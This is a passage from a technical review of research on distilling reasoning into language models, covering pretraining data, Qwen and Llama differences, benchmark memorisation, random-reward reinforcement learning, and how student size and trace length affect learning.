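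The catching-up model also received less reasoning data than the 200 billion tokens used in pretraining. Standard fine-tuning used 4.8 million samples, so the extra 4.8 million would have had to average about 42,000 tokens each to supply that much, and the researchers capped the length at 32,000. The high-quality set also has only 1.2 million examples, so doubling the fine-tuning would mostly have repeated traces the model had already trained on. The experiment therefore shows that doubling the fine-tuning does not replace a much larger and more varied supply of reasoning data in pretraining, but it leaves open whether the same amount of data works better early than late.

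Even so, this is much stronger evidence than any comparison between Qwen and Llama, because the students shared a developer, size, architecture and token budget. Their scores still differed by up to 21 points after identical fine-tuning, so pretraining data alone can produce differences as large as many of those between families.

Part of the difference existed before fine-tuning. On an easier group of tests, the model without reasoning data averaged 52.7, the one with the small set 55.0, and the other two 64.1 each. Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplified the early advantage, but they changed the tests between the two stages, so subtracting a model's earlier score from its later one doesn't measure its gain. In mathematics, the model with the diverse set led the one without reasoning data by 28 points before fine-tuning and by 18 after it, when the tests also included the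 AIME.

After the same fine-tuning, the two models that had tied at 64.1 were 4.3 points apart, with the one pretrained on both sets ahead of the one pretrained on the diverse set alone. The extra pretraining data had not changed its average before fine-tuning, and Akter and colleagues describe the benefit as latent. Evidently, something that a starting score doesn't measure can affect how much a student will gain. But the extra data were the same traces later used for fine-tuning, so this model may simply have benefited from more passes through them.

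The researchers also trained the two extreme models with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. The one pretrained on both sets scored 45.2 on AIME24, and the one pretrained without reasoning data scored 12.3.

These results make it harder to distinguish elicited ability from taught ability. The small set consists of teachers' traces, so a model pretrained on it has already undergone a kind of distillation. If fine-tuning then elicits an ability the model already had, that ability may still have come from traces seen during pretraining.

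### Checking and backtracking in Qwen and Llama

Much of the other evidence about pretraining comes from reinforcement learning. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in the same way on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Countdown requires search but hardly any mathematical knowledge. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30.

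The researchers used another language model to count four habits in the students' answers: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Llama-3.1-70B showed more of them than the 3B Llama but still rarely backtracked.

That is only a correlation, so Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's habits and repeated the training. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed chosen habits, and fine-tuned Llama on a small number of them. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned Llama matched Qwen. When the fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, or only placeholder tokens of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent, so longer answers alone were not enough. Examples with the right habits but wrong final answers worked as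 well as those with correct answers.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed the pretraining text instead. They sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, by whether they contained the four habits. They had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite both groups as questions with reasoning and answers, then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. Llama later improved about as much as Qwen if it had trained on the habit-rich text, but improved little if it had trained on the control text. Qwen's writing style cannot explain the difference, because the same Qwen model rewrote both groups.

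The fine-tuning on Claude's solutions was itself a small reasoning distillation, by the definition used here. It gave Llama habits that it had rarely shown, and reinforcement learning then strengthened backtracking and checking while the other two declined. This looks more like teaching than elicitation, but 8.3 million tokens is tiny beside a full pretraining corpus, and the fine-tuning may only have drawn out habits Llama had already learned. *SkillFactory* suggests that a strong teacher may not be necessary. It rearranges samples of a model's own output so that they show checking and retrying, fine-tunes the model on them, and then applies reinforcement learning.

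### Mid-training Llama

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked in *OctoThinker* whether more mid-training could make Llama respond to reinforcement learning as Qwen does. During reinforcement learning, Llama-3.2-3B without the extra mid-training tended to write a boxed answer at once and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, while Qwen2.5-3B's answers grew longer at a reasonable rate and its scores rose substantially.

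In short trials, Llama's gains from reinforcement learning depended heavily on which mathematical text it had trained on first. It gained significantly after 20 billion tokens of MegaMath-Web-Pro, a refined web collection, but gained little and again fell into repetition after the same amount of FineMath-4plus, another such collection. The researchers then trained Llama on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical web text, followed by 20 billion tokens of one of three mixtures. Nearly a third of the "long" mixture was long reasoning traces, many of them from R1. The "short" mixture used brief worked solutions, and a hybrid combined the two types.

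| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH500 before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Original | 7.4 |
| After 200 billion tokens | 22.4 |
| After the long mixture | 25.8 |
| After the hybrid mixture | 30.8 |
| After the short mixture | 31.4 |

After reinforcement learning, the model with the long mixture performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two were slightly worse, especially on hard tests. The models' ranking before reinforcement learning predicted their ranking afterwards poorly. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with models mid-trained on 70 and 100 billion tokens. The two scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the one trained on 100 billion did better afterwards.

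*OctoThinker* shows that Llama's architecture does not prevent it from reaching Qwen's level at this size. The paper does not identify what Qwen learnt, since Alibaba's data may have differed from Llama's in many other ways. The long mixture also contained billions of tokens from reasoning traces, so the mid-training included a large amount of distillation.

Neither experiment measures how much Qwen and Llama would gain from distillation alone, and reinforcement learning is an imperfect substitute. Llama's failure shows that useful habits were too rare in its own answers, but traces can supply those habits, as Claude's examples did. A model that fails to improve under reinforcement learning may therefore still be able to learn from a teacher.

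### Memorised test questions

Some of Qwen's advantage may also come from memorization, since its pretraining data may have included the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this by giving models the opening of each question and checking whether they could reproduce the rest word for word.

One MATH500 question asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The first 40 per cent of the question mentions neither 2²⁴ nor powers, but Qwen2.5-7B, given only that part, wrote out the rest exactly and gave the right answer, 7. Given the same text, Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question about divisors. The table shows how often each model completed a question exactly from its first 60 per cent.

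| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME24 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME25 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last two tests were released after the Qwen2.5 models, and Qwen does no better than Llama on them. This makes it hard to attribute Qwen's results in the other rows to skill at guessing how a mathematics question will end. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH500 questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2.0 and 1.0 per cent.

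The mathematics version of Qwen had memorised much more of MATH500 than the general version. Wu and colleagues did not report in their main results whether this is also true at 1.5B. If it is, the smaller learnability gap in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may be partly due to memorised questions. Memorisation may also partly explain the scores reported by DeepSeek and by Luo and colleagues for students trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

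Contamination can make the gain from distillation look smaller or larger than it should. Suppose distillation would raise a model's accuracy on a 100-problem test from 40 to 80 per cent if the model had memorised none of the answers, but it has memorised 30 of them. If it already gives those answers before distillation, its score rises from 58 to 86, a gain of 28 points instead of 40. If it retrieves them only after distillation, and until then does no better on those problems than on the rest, its score rises from 40 to 86, a gain of 46 points. In both cases the final score is 86 instead of 80.

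Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps to see how Qwen and Llama learn on problems that neither could have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on expressions of five and ten steps, giving higher rewards for answers closer to the true value. Qwen's average reward rose above its best from 16 attempts at each problem before training, but Llama's did not. The researchers conclude that Qwen is stronger at mathematics. So contamination inflates Qwen's scores on the older tests but does not explain the whole difference between the families.

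### Gains from random rewards

The contamination tests grew out of a dispute about how little training Qwen needs. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with randomly assigned rewards. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2.

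A random reward contains no information about the right answer, so the source of any improvement must already have been in the model or the prompt. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's habit of writing out a solution as computer code without running it. Qwen did this in 65 per cent of its answers before training and in more than 90 per cent afterwards, and such answers were more often correct. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* describes the effect as the strengthening of an existing habit, which can raise scores without teaching any new reasoning skill.

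They trace the effect to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a limit of 20 per cent in each direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 then has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. When rewards are random, the average update pushes a probability back up if it falls below the lower limit and back down if it rises above the upper one. No probability can exceed 1, so the updates can only push this token up. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so they can push it either way. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely.

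Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but argue that it worked by retrieving memorised answers. On their arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved performance, but random ones did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that such training switches Qwen from reasoning to recalling stored answers. However, the arithmetic experiment cannot settle whether Qwen was recalling answers, because its problems are not just newer than those in MATH500 but also require long decimal calculations, where imitating a program without running it may help little.

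*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains, and that stronger models benefit because they give fewer wrong answers, so fewer wrong answers are rewarded by chance. It also reports training on problems from collections not listed among the sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data, and takes this as evidence against contamination. This evidence is weak because those collections include AMC and AIME problems, and Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete many questions from both contests. Even uncontaminated training problems would not rule out contamination in the test problems.

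Other critics questioned the size of the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations of the same models and found discrepancies. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only brought it up to the score it could already reach without a chat template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the original team, reported that an irrelevant prompt improved the model's MATH500 result by 19.4 per cent over Qwen's default prompt, without any training.

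According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the dispute was still open in October 2026. The review notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanish on AIME 2025. Contamination would explain this, but so would training that only made Qwen's existing skills more reliable, since that would solve few problems as hard as the AIME's.

### The same model at different points in its training

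The latest experiment, by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compares versions of one model rather than different families. They took saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its pretraining and mid-training and gave each copy the same reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems, with either correct or random rewards.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than half a point on average. At the end of pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5 per cent, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5 per cent. The problems were synthetic, so the model could not have memorised them, which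 shows that random rewards can work without contamination.

The effect was erratic. Four of the eight runs at that point in mid-training accounted for most of the gain. Across twelve mid-training copies, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points.

In a further test, similar in design to a distillation experiment, Mao and colleagues took one copy from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens later, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. On answers written by the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. On answers written by the later copy, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. The two copies had the same architecture, size and developer, and the training text in this test was identical, so the difference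 must come from what the later copy had learnt in mid-training. Unlike distillation, which trains a student to imitate every trace, training with random rewards raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others by chance.

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, as in distillation. Complete solutions began to help with copies of the model saved earlier in pretraining, while solutions with the numbers masked helped most with later copies. An early copy can apparently learn from full solutions even when it has little existing ability for a weaker training signal to draw out.

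Mao and colleagues caution that random rewards may only make the model's word choices more reliable. In one test they replaced the questions with random tokens. The accuracy of a mid-training checkpoint on real problems still rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Without that instruction, it never exceeded 23 per cent. The model can hardly have learnt new mathematics from meaningless questions and random rewards, so it must have learnt to make better use of skills it already had. The researchers have not yet measured pass@k, which would show whether the model could already have solved the same problems before training, given several attempts.

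## Small students, long traces and strong teachers

Comparing models of different sizes within one family shows how a student's size affects what it learns from a trace. The learnability gap appeared in several mathematics experiments. Students with 3B parameters or fewer scored lower when trained on long traces than when trained on short ones, while larger students did better with long traces.

A similar problem appeared years earlier in image classification, where students learnt from the probabilities a teacher gave to every possible label. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that larger and more accurate teachers sometimes produced less accurate students, and blamed a mismatch in capacity. *Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap via Spherical Knowledge Distillation* (2020) gives the example of a 14-layer student whose accuracy falls once its teacher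 has more than 32 layers. *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) discusses the same effect in language models. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, found that a larger teacher tends to give the wrong labels more similar probabilities, and traced the effect to this. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that improving a teacher beyond a certain point can make its student worse. A student that trains on written traces never receives the teacher's probabilities, so explanations based on them do not carry over directly.

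### Two gaps in ten students

Li and colleagues trained six Qwen2.5 and four Llama 3 instruct models on teacher traces for the 7,500 training problems in MATH, the dataset from which MATH500 is drawn. QwQ-32B-Preview generated the long traces and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct the short ones. These teachers are the same size and from the same family, so their traces differ mainly in style. A second comparison varied the teacher's size, using traces from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

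Each student went through its traces twice and then took five tests: MATH, GSM8K, AIME24, AMC23 (40 problems) and OlympiadBench (675 olympiad problems). If P is the average of the five scores, the two gaps are

$$\Delta_{\text{long}} = P_{\text{long}} - P_{\text{short}} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{large}} = P_{\text{large}} - P_{\text{small}}$$

The subscripts on P give the kind of trace or the size of the teacher. A negative gap means the student did better with the simpler traces or the smaller teacher. The researchers calculated the gaps from unrounded scores.

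| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Long-trace gap | Large teacher | Small teacher | Large-teacher gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | 16.9 | 20.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | 32.2 | 33.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | 39.7 | 39.4 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | 48.9 | 42.3 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | 52.9 | 49.9 | +3.0 |
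| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | 59.5 | 53.0 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | 16.5 | 18.5 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | 32.8 | 31.2 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | 25.6 | 25.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | 57.6 | 53.3 | +4.3 |

In both families, the long-trace gap is negative for every student up to 3B and positive for every larger one. The averages are noisy because the AIME and the AMC make up two fifths of each average but have only 70 problems in total. One AIME problem moves a student's average by 0.67 points, which is more than the gap for Llama-3.2-3B. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so its scores are less noisy, and each of the ten students has a MATH gap with the same sign as its average gap. The five smallest students scored between 2.1 and 10.7 points lower on MATH after long traces than after short ones.

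The results for the larger students are harder to interpret. About 10 of the 13.7 points for Qwen2.5-32B come from the AIME and the AMC, where it solved nine more problems on each test after training on long traces than after training on short ones. Li and colleagues also trained only the students of 14B and above with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, so size and training method change together there. Llama-3.1-8B has a positive gap partly because it did badly with short traces, scoring below the 3B Llama. It also finished at least six points below the 3B model with either teacher in the second comparison.

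The large-teacher gap is weaker and turns positive at 3B. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, five AMC problems account for 2.5 of the 3.5 points, and the smaller teacher's advantage on MATH is less than one point. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with pairs of Llama and Gemma teachers, and the 0.5B and 1B students again did better with the smaller teacher, but always by less than two points. For the larger students, the comparison provides little evidence about capacity. The small teacher was a 3B model, so the comparison was in effect between a teacher stronger than the student and one that was weaker. Yang and colleagues likewise found, in a grid of 11 teachers, that neither a teacher's size nor its own test scores reliably predicted how well its students would do.

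Small base models generally had larger gaps than small instruct models. A base model may still have to learn when to stop, and long traces are poor examples of this. Mathematics-specialised students also had a smaller gap, so a student's prior training seems to matter as well as its size.

Li and colleagues also examined how training on long traces had changed Qwen2.5-3B. They had the trained student write solutions and checked how highly the original model would have ranked each token. The tokens whose rank had shifted most were mostly words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". In one problem, the student had to find the largest y that satisfies x² + y² = 14x + 48y. It completed the squares, obtained a circle with centre (7, 24) and radius 25, and found the answer, 49. It then returned to the result several times and repeated the derivation.

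The algebra in such solutions consists mostly of tokens that the original model already ranked highly, so training changed the style of this student's text more than the mathematics. The new style can still be useful, since "wait" can introduce a check that catches a mistake.

### Scores before distillation

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated the Qwen half of the experiment with the original traces and training settings. They also tested the students before distillation, using the same prompt. Distillation had lowered the student's score in most student-teacher pairs.

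In those cases the gap is the difference between two amounts of damage, so even a positive gap does not show that the student learnt to reason better. Kajitsuka and colleagues do not determine what caused the damage. The students may have forgotten some of what they knew, or the traces may have been worse training material than the text Alibaba had already used to tune these models. The new measurements cover only Qwen students, so there are still no starting scores for the Llama students.

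Kajitsuka and colleagues also object to a filter in the original experiment. For each comparison, Li and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, which left 5,383 for comparing long and short traces and 4,539 for comparing large and small teachers. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the traces, because both sets cover the same problems. But it removes an advantage of stronger teachers, which usually provide more correct traces, including solutions to harder problems. A developer choosing a teacher would keep all of those traces.

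### Mixing long and short traces

Li and colleagues proposed addressing the gap by mixing one long trace with every four short ones. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9 after training on the mixture, against 43.4 with short traces alone and 40.3 with long ones. Its answers averaged about 1,250 tokens, compared with 580 after training on short traces and 3,380 after training on long ones. Mixing traces from the large and small teachers in the same proportion gave almost the same score, 45.8.

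However, the mixtures also came with different training settings. Standard training used batches of two traces, while the mixtures used batches of 20. The student's parameters are updated once per batch, so two passes through N traces take N updates in standard training but only N/10 with a mixture. If each update does a little damage, a student with a tenth of the updates will look better whatever its traces contain.

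Kajitsuka and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. When they used the larger batches for standard training, the student trained only on the large teacher's traces did at least as well as the one trained on the mixture of teachers. Students trained with fewer updates also lost less of their original score. This experiment did not cover the mixture of long and short traces, or the 3B students for which Li and colleagues had reported the benefit.

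Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *MI-Distillation*. They trained two 3B instruct models on 7,500 MATH problems, using a batch size of 32 for every kind of trace. The long traces came from the finished version of QwQ-32B. The two groups used different sets of tests, so the scores in the table are comparable only within a column.

| Traces | Qwen2.5-3B (Li) | Qwen2.5-3B (Lan) | Llama-3.2-3B (Li) | Llama-3.2-3B (Lan) |
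|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 43.4 | 37.8 | 33.1 | 30.7 |
| Long | 40.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 27.7 |
| One long to four short | 45.9 | 34.6 | 35.1 | 28.6 |
| Larger and smaller teachers mixed | 45.8 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 31.5 |

With equal batches, adding long traces to short ones made both students worse than short traces alone. The mixture of teacher sizes still scored about one point higher. In their version of this mixture, Lan and colleagues combined short traces from a 32B and a 14B teacher, but they did not train a student on the 14B teacher's traces alone, so the small advantage could come from that teacher rather than from the mixing.

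To vary the style of the traces more gradually, Lan and colleagues also averaged the parameters of QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in different proportions, producing teachers whose traces ranged from long to short. Qwen2.5-3B scored 54.1 on MATH500 after training on traces from pure QwQ and 58.7 when the instruct model made up a fifth of the blend. When the instruct model made up two fifths or more, up to the pure instruct model, the score stayed between 62.2 and 63.5. Most of the harm therefore came from the longest traces, and moderately long ones did about as well as the shortest.

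To explain why size matters, Lan and colleagues measured how much each kind of trace would change a student's parameters. Long traces produced larger changes than short ones at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. From 3B upwards, these changes were also concentrated in fewer directions, which the researchers take as a sign that larger students can turn a long trace into a coherent update. But the effect was about as strong at 3B as at 7B, and only the 7B student did better with long traces, so concentration alone can't explain why the advantage shifts from short to long traces between those sizes.

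### Puzzles on which distillation helps

To compare teachers on tasks where distillation works, Kajitsuka and colleagues used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks such as sorting words, closing brackets and tracking objects as people swap them. They selected 15 tasks on which the teachers' average score exceeded the students' by more than 30 points. None of the five mathematics tests met that condition.

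Most of the tasks have 250 problems, 150 for training and 100 for testing. This time the researchers kept every correct trace from each teacher and used only students smaller than their teachers. One comparison used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as teachers, and the other used the same short-trace and long-trace teachers as before. The table gives averages over the 15 tasks. The starting scores cover all the problems in each task, while the other scores cover only the test problems.

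| Student | Before | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Every average rose by at least 11 points, so small students can gain a lot from a teacher's traces. On the task with seven swapped objects, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 16 to 94 per cent after training on 132 traces from the 14B teacher. Guessing among seven options would score about 14 per cent, so the starting score is no evidence that the student could already follow the swaps. But the procedure is simple, and training on so few examples may only have brought out a skill that the student already had but didn't show with the original prompt.

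On these averages, the large-teacher gap appears only at 0.5B, where the student scored more than four points higher with the 14B teacher. The difference was almost the same when Kajitsuka and colleagues restored the filter, so the filter does not explain it. Students of every size scored slightly higher with long traces, so the long-trace gap is absent.

Kajitsuka and colleagues also counted the tasks on which the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher, or with short traces, and the advantage shrank or reversed as the students grew. They left out tasks on which distillation did not consistently help. When the teachers differed in size, the pattern appeared in 8 of the remaining 11 tasks. In the task with three swapped objects, for example, the 0.5B student scored 95 with the 14B teacher and 69 with the 72B one, while the 1.5B student scored 100 and 99. The pattern appeared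 in 1 of 5 tasks with Gemma-2 teachers of 9B and 27B, and in only 2 of 10 when the traces differed in length.

Many of the differences behind these counts are small, and nearly all come from single training runs. With 100 test problems, a score of 50 per cent has a standard error of five points. In three of the eight tasks, the smaller teacher's lead at 0.5B was five points or less. In the trace-length comparison, the 0.5B student did better with short traces in six of the ten tasks, but Kajitsuka and colleagues counted only two, because in the other four the lead was tiny or grew with the student's size. Counting only leads of more than five points at 0.5B brings the tallies much closer, to 5 of 11 for teacher size and 3 of 10 for trace length.

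The researchers argue that noise is more likely to hide the pattern than to create it, because the pattern requires the weaker teacher's student to do better. But noise alone would put that student ahead about half the time. They repeated four tasks with three random seeds and found no gap that stood out from the variation between runs. None of those four was among the eight tasks counted as showing the pattern, so the repeated runs do not test the positive cases.

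The comparison of long and short traces is also weak because the long traces on these puzzles were probably not very long. Students trained on them wrote answers averaging 340 to 450 tokens, against 235 to 300 for students trained on short traces. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the long-trace version of Qwen2.5-3B wrote nearly 3,400. The puzzle results therefore show that small students can handle somewhat longer reasoning, but they hardly test traces of several thousand tokens.

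When one teacher is much better at a task, its advantage can outweigh any learnability gap. On the bracket-closing task, the 72B teacher supplied 90 correct traces and the 14B teacher only 49. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 49 when trained on the 72B teacher's traces and 14 when trained on the 14B teacher's. When the researchers restricted both sets to the 44 problems that both teachers had solved, the student scored 12 with either, so the stronger teacher had helped mainly by providing more examples. Kajitsuka and colleagues advise developers to check first that distillation improves on the starting score, and then to prefer the stronger teacher if one is substantially better.

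They also tried three tasks just below their 30-point threshold, and the results varied widely. On multi-step arithmetic, Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 27 to 89 with the 72B teacher but only to 58 with the 14B one, the opposite of what a learnability gap would predict. On an object-counting task, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82 to between 40 and 56 with all four sets of traces, so distillation can evidently harm a larger student too.

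### Answers that never finish

The evidence that long traces work poorly for small students is stronger in mathematics. Lan and colleagues' 3B students averaged 5.5 and 3.0 points lower after training on long traces than after training on short ones, with equal batches. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in three even smaller instruct models, and they also measured the models' scores before distillation.

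They used three pairs of teachers, each with a reasoning model and an instruct model, and trained the students with LoRA on 1,015 to 2,261 MATH problems. For each combination, they trained three students with different random seeds and tested them on 200 MATH500 problems. The table averages the scores over the three pairs.

| Student | Before | After short traces | After long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
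| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35.1 | 28.5 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.3 | 27.9 | 14.6 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 22.2 | 16.5 | 10.8 |
| Average | 26.9 | 24.3 | 13.9 |

Long traces harmed all three students and left them with lower scores than short traces did in all nine combinations of student and teacher pair. Short traces harmed Qwen and OLMo but raised Llama's average by 4.6 points. Qwen still finished slightly ahead of Llama.

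Much of the damage from long traces came from answers that ran on until they reached the output limit. Between 51 and 87 per cent of the long-trace students' answers did so, compared with 4 to 22 per cent for the short-trace students. The long traces averaged 2,100 to 3,100 tokens, but the Qwen and Llama students trained on them wrote 5,100 to 7,000. In one test problem, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to find how many positive whole-number divisors 196 has. It divided 196 by one number after another and was still repeating itself when it reached the limit of 7,680 tokens. OLMo's results are less informative, because its shorter context cut off some training traces and limited its answers to 3,840 tokens.

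The students had learned the length and hesitant style of the traces but not how to finish a solution. When long-trace students finished, they were right more often than short-trace students in eight of the nine combinations, although they probably finished mainly on easier problems. When the researchers cut the long-trace students' answers off at about 1,080 tokens on average and asked for a final answer immediately, the average score rose only from 13.9 to 16.0.

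Kim, Jung and colleagues then looked for the long-trace style in the parameters that training had added. They identified directions in this update shared by students whose teachers wrote long, reflective solutions, and removed them. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" almost disappeared, answers shortened to about 1,080 tokens, and average accuracy rose to 24.7, close to the 26.9 before distillation. But removing random directions that accounted for as much of the update also raised accuracy, to 22.5. The recovery may therefore come largely from undoing much of the training, and no version of the edited students beat the original average. These students had trained on at most 2,261 traces, and a larger set might teach them to complete their solutions.

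## How the amount of training changes the result for small students

Small students may do badly with long traces because they have too few parameters to learn from them, or because they have trained on too few of them. If the problem is too few traces, a student's score should recover with more training and eventually pass its starting value, whereas if the problem is size, the score should stay low however many traces it trains on. Most of the experiments in which small students' scores fell used fewer than 8,000 traces, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

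### From 8,000 to 220,000 traces

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine instruct models on different numbers of R1's traces. (This is a different group from the one that compared R1's traces with QwQ's.) The students were five Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B, three Llama 3 models from 1B to 8B, and Gemma-3-1B. The training sets ranged from 8,000 to 220,000 mathematical traces, with one correct trace per problem. They tested each student before and after training and averaged its accuracy over AIME24, AMC23 and MATH500.

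Training on 8,000 traces lowered scores in all three families. Even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50 to 45, and Gemma-3-1B dropped from 24 to about 6. With larger sets, every student recovered at least part of its loss. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its starting score with 16,000 traces and reached 66 with 32,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 to pass its starting score, and then only slightly. The two weakest students never regained their starting scores. With all 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11, against 14 before distillation, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15, against 24.

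Gemma's result doesn't fit either explanation well. Its score more than doubled between the smallest and largest training sets, so the extra traces helped, but after 220,000 traces it was still nine points lower than before distillation.

These runs differed in more than the number of traces. The last two columns below follow from the training settings that Luo and colleagues report.

| Different traces | Passes | Traces per batch | Updates | Traces processed |
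|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4 | 8 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| 16,000 | 4 | 16 | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| 32,000 | 4 | 32 | 4,000 | 128,000 |
| 64,000 | 3 | 64 | 3,000 | 192,000 |
| 128,000 | 3 | 128 | 3,000 | 384,000 |
| 220,000 | 2 | 128 | about 3,400 | 440,000 |

Students given more traces did not receive more updates, so the number of updates cannot explain their recovery. But each update used a larger batch, which makes its direction less erratic, and the learning rate was the same throughout. The students with 8,000 traces took 4,000 fairly large steps, each based on only eight traces, and this schedule may have caused some of the damage. Kajitsuka and colleagues had already found that Qwen2.5-7B lost less of its original score with larger batches and fewer updates.

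### Longer answers and accumulated errors

Luo and colleagues argue that students pick up the style of long traces before they learn to use it. The Qwen students re-examined earlier work in fewer than 5 per cent of their MATH500 answers before distillation, and in about 75 per cent after training on 8,000 traces. In the 1.5B and 3B students, these reflective answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others. Some of that difference probably arises because harder problems need both more checking and more working. But if the new style does lengthen answers, it also adds steps, and a mistake in any step can spoil the ones after it.

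If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and one mistake ruins the answer, a 50-step solution succeeds about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and a 300-step solution succeeds about 5 per cent of the time.

This calculation cannot be the whole story, because large students write long answers and still become more accurate. It leaves out self-correction. Let e be the chance that a step introduces a mistake, and r the chance that a step taken after a mistake repairs it. The probability that the solution is on the right track after n steps is then

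$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

With e = 0.01 and no correction (r = 0), this gives the same 5 per cent after 300 steps. It gives 12 per cent if r is 0.001 and 83 per cent if r is 0.05, and the 83 per cent hardly falls as the answer gets longer. Long answers therefore do little harm to a student that can correct its mistakes, but a student that can't is very likely to end up wrong. A student that has learnt only the wording of a check has this problem, because it writes the extra steps without correcting anything.

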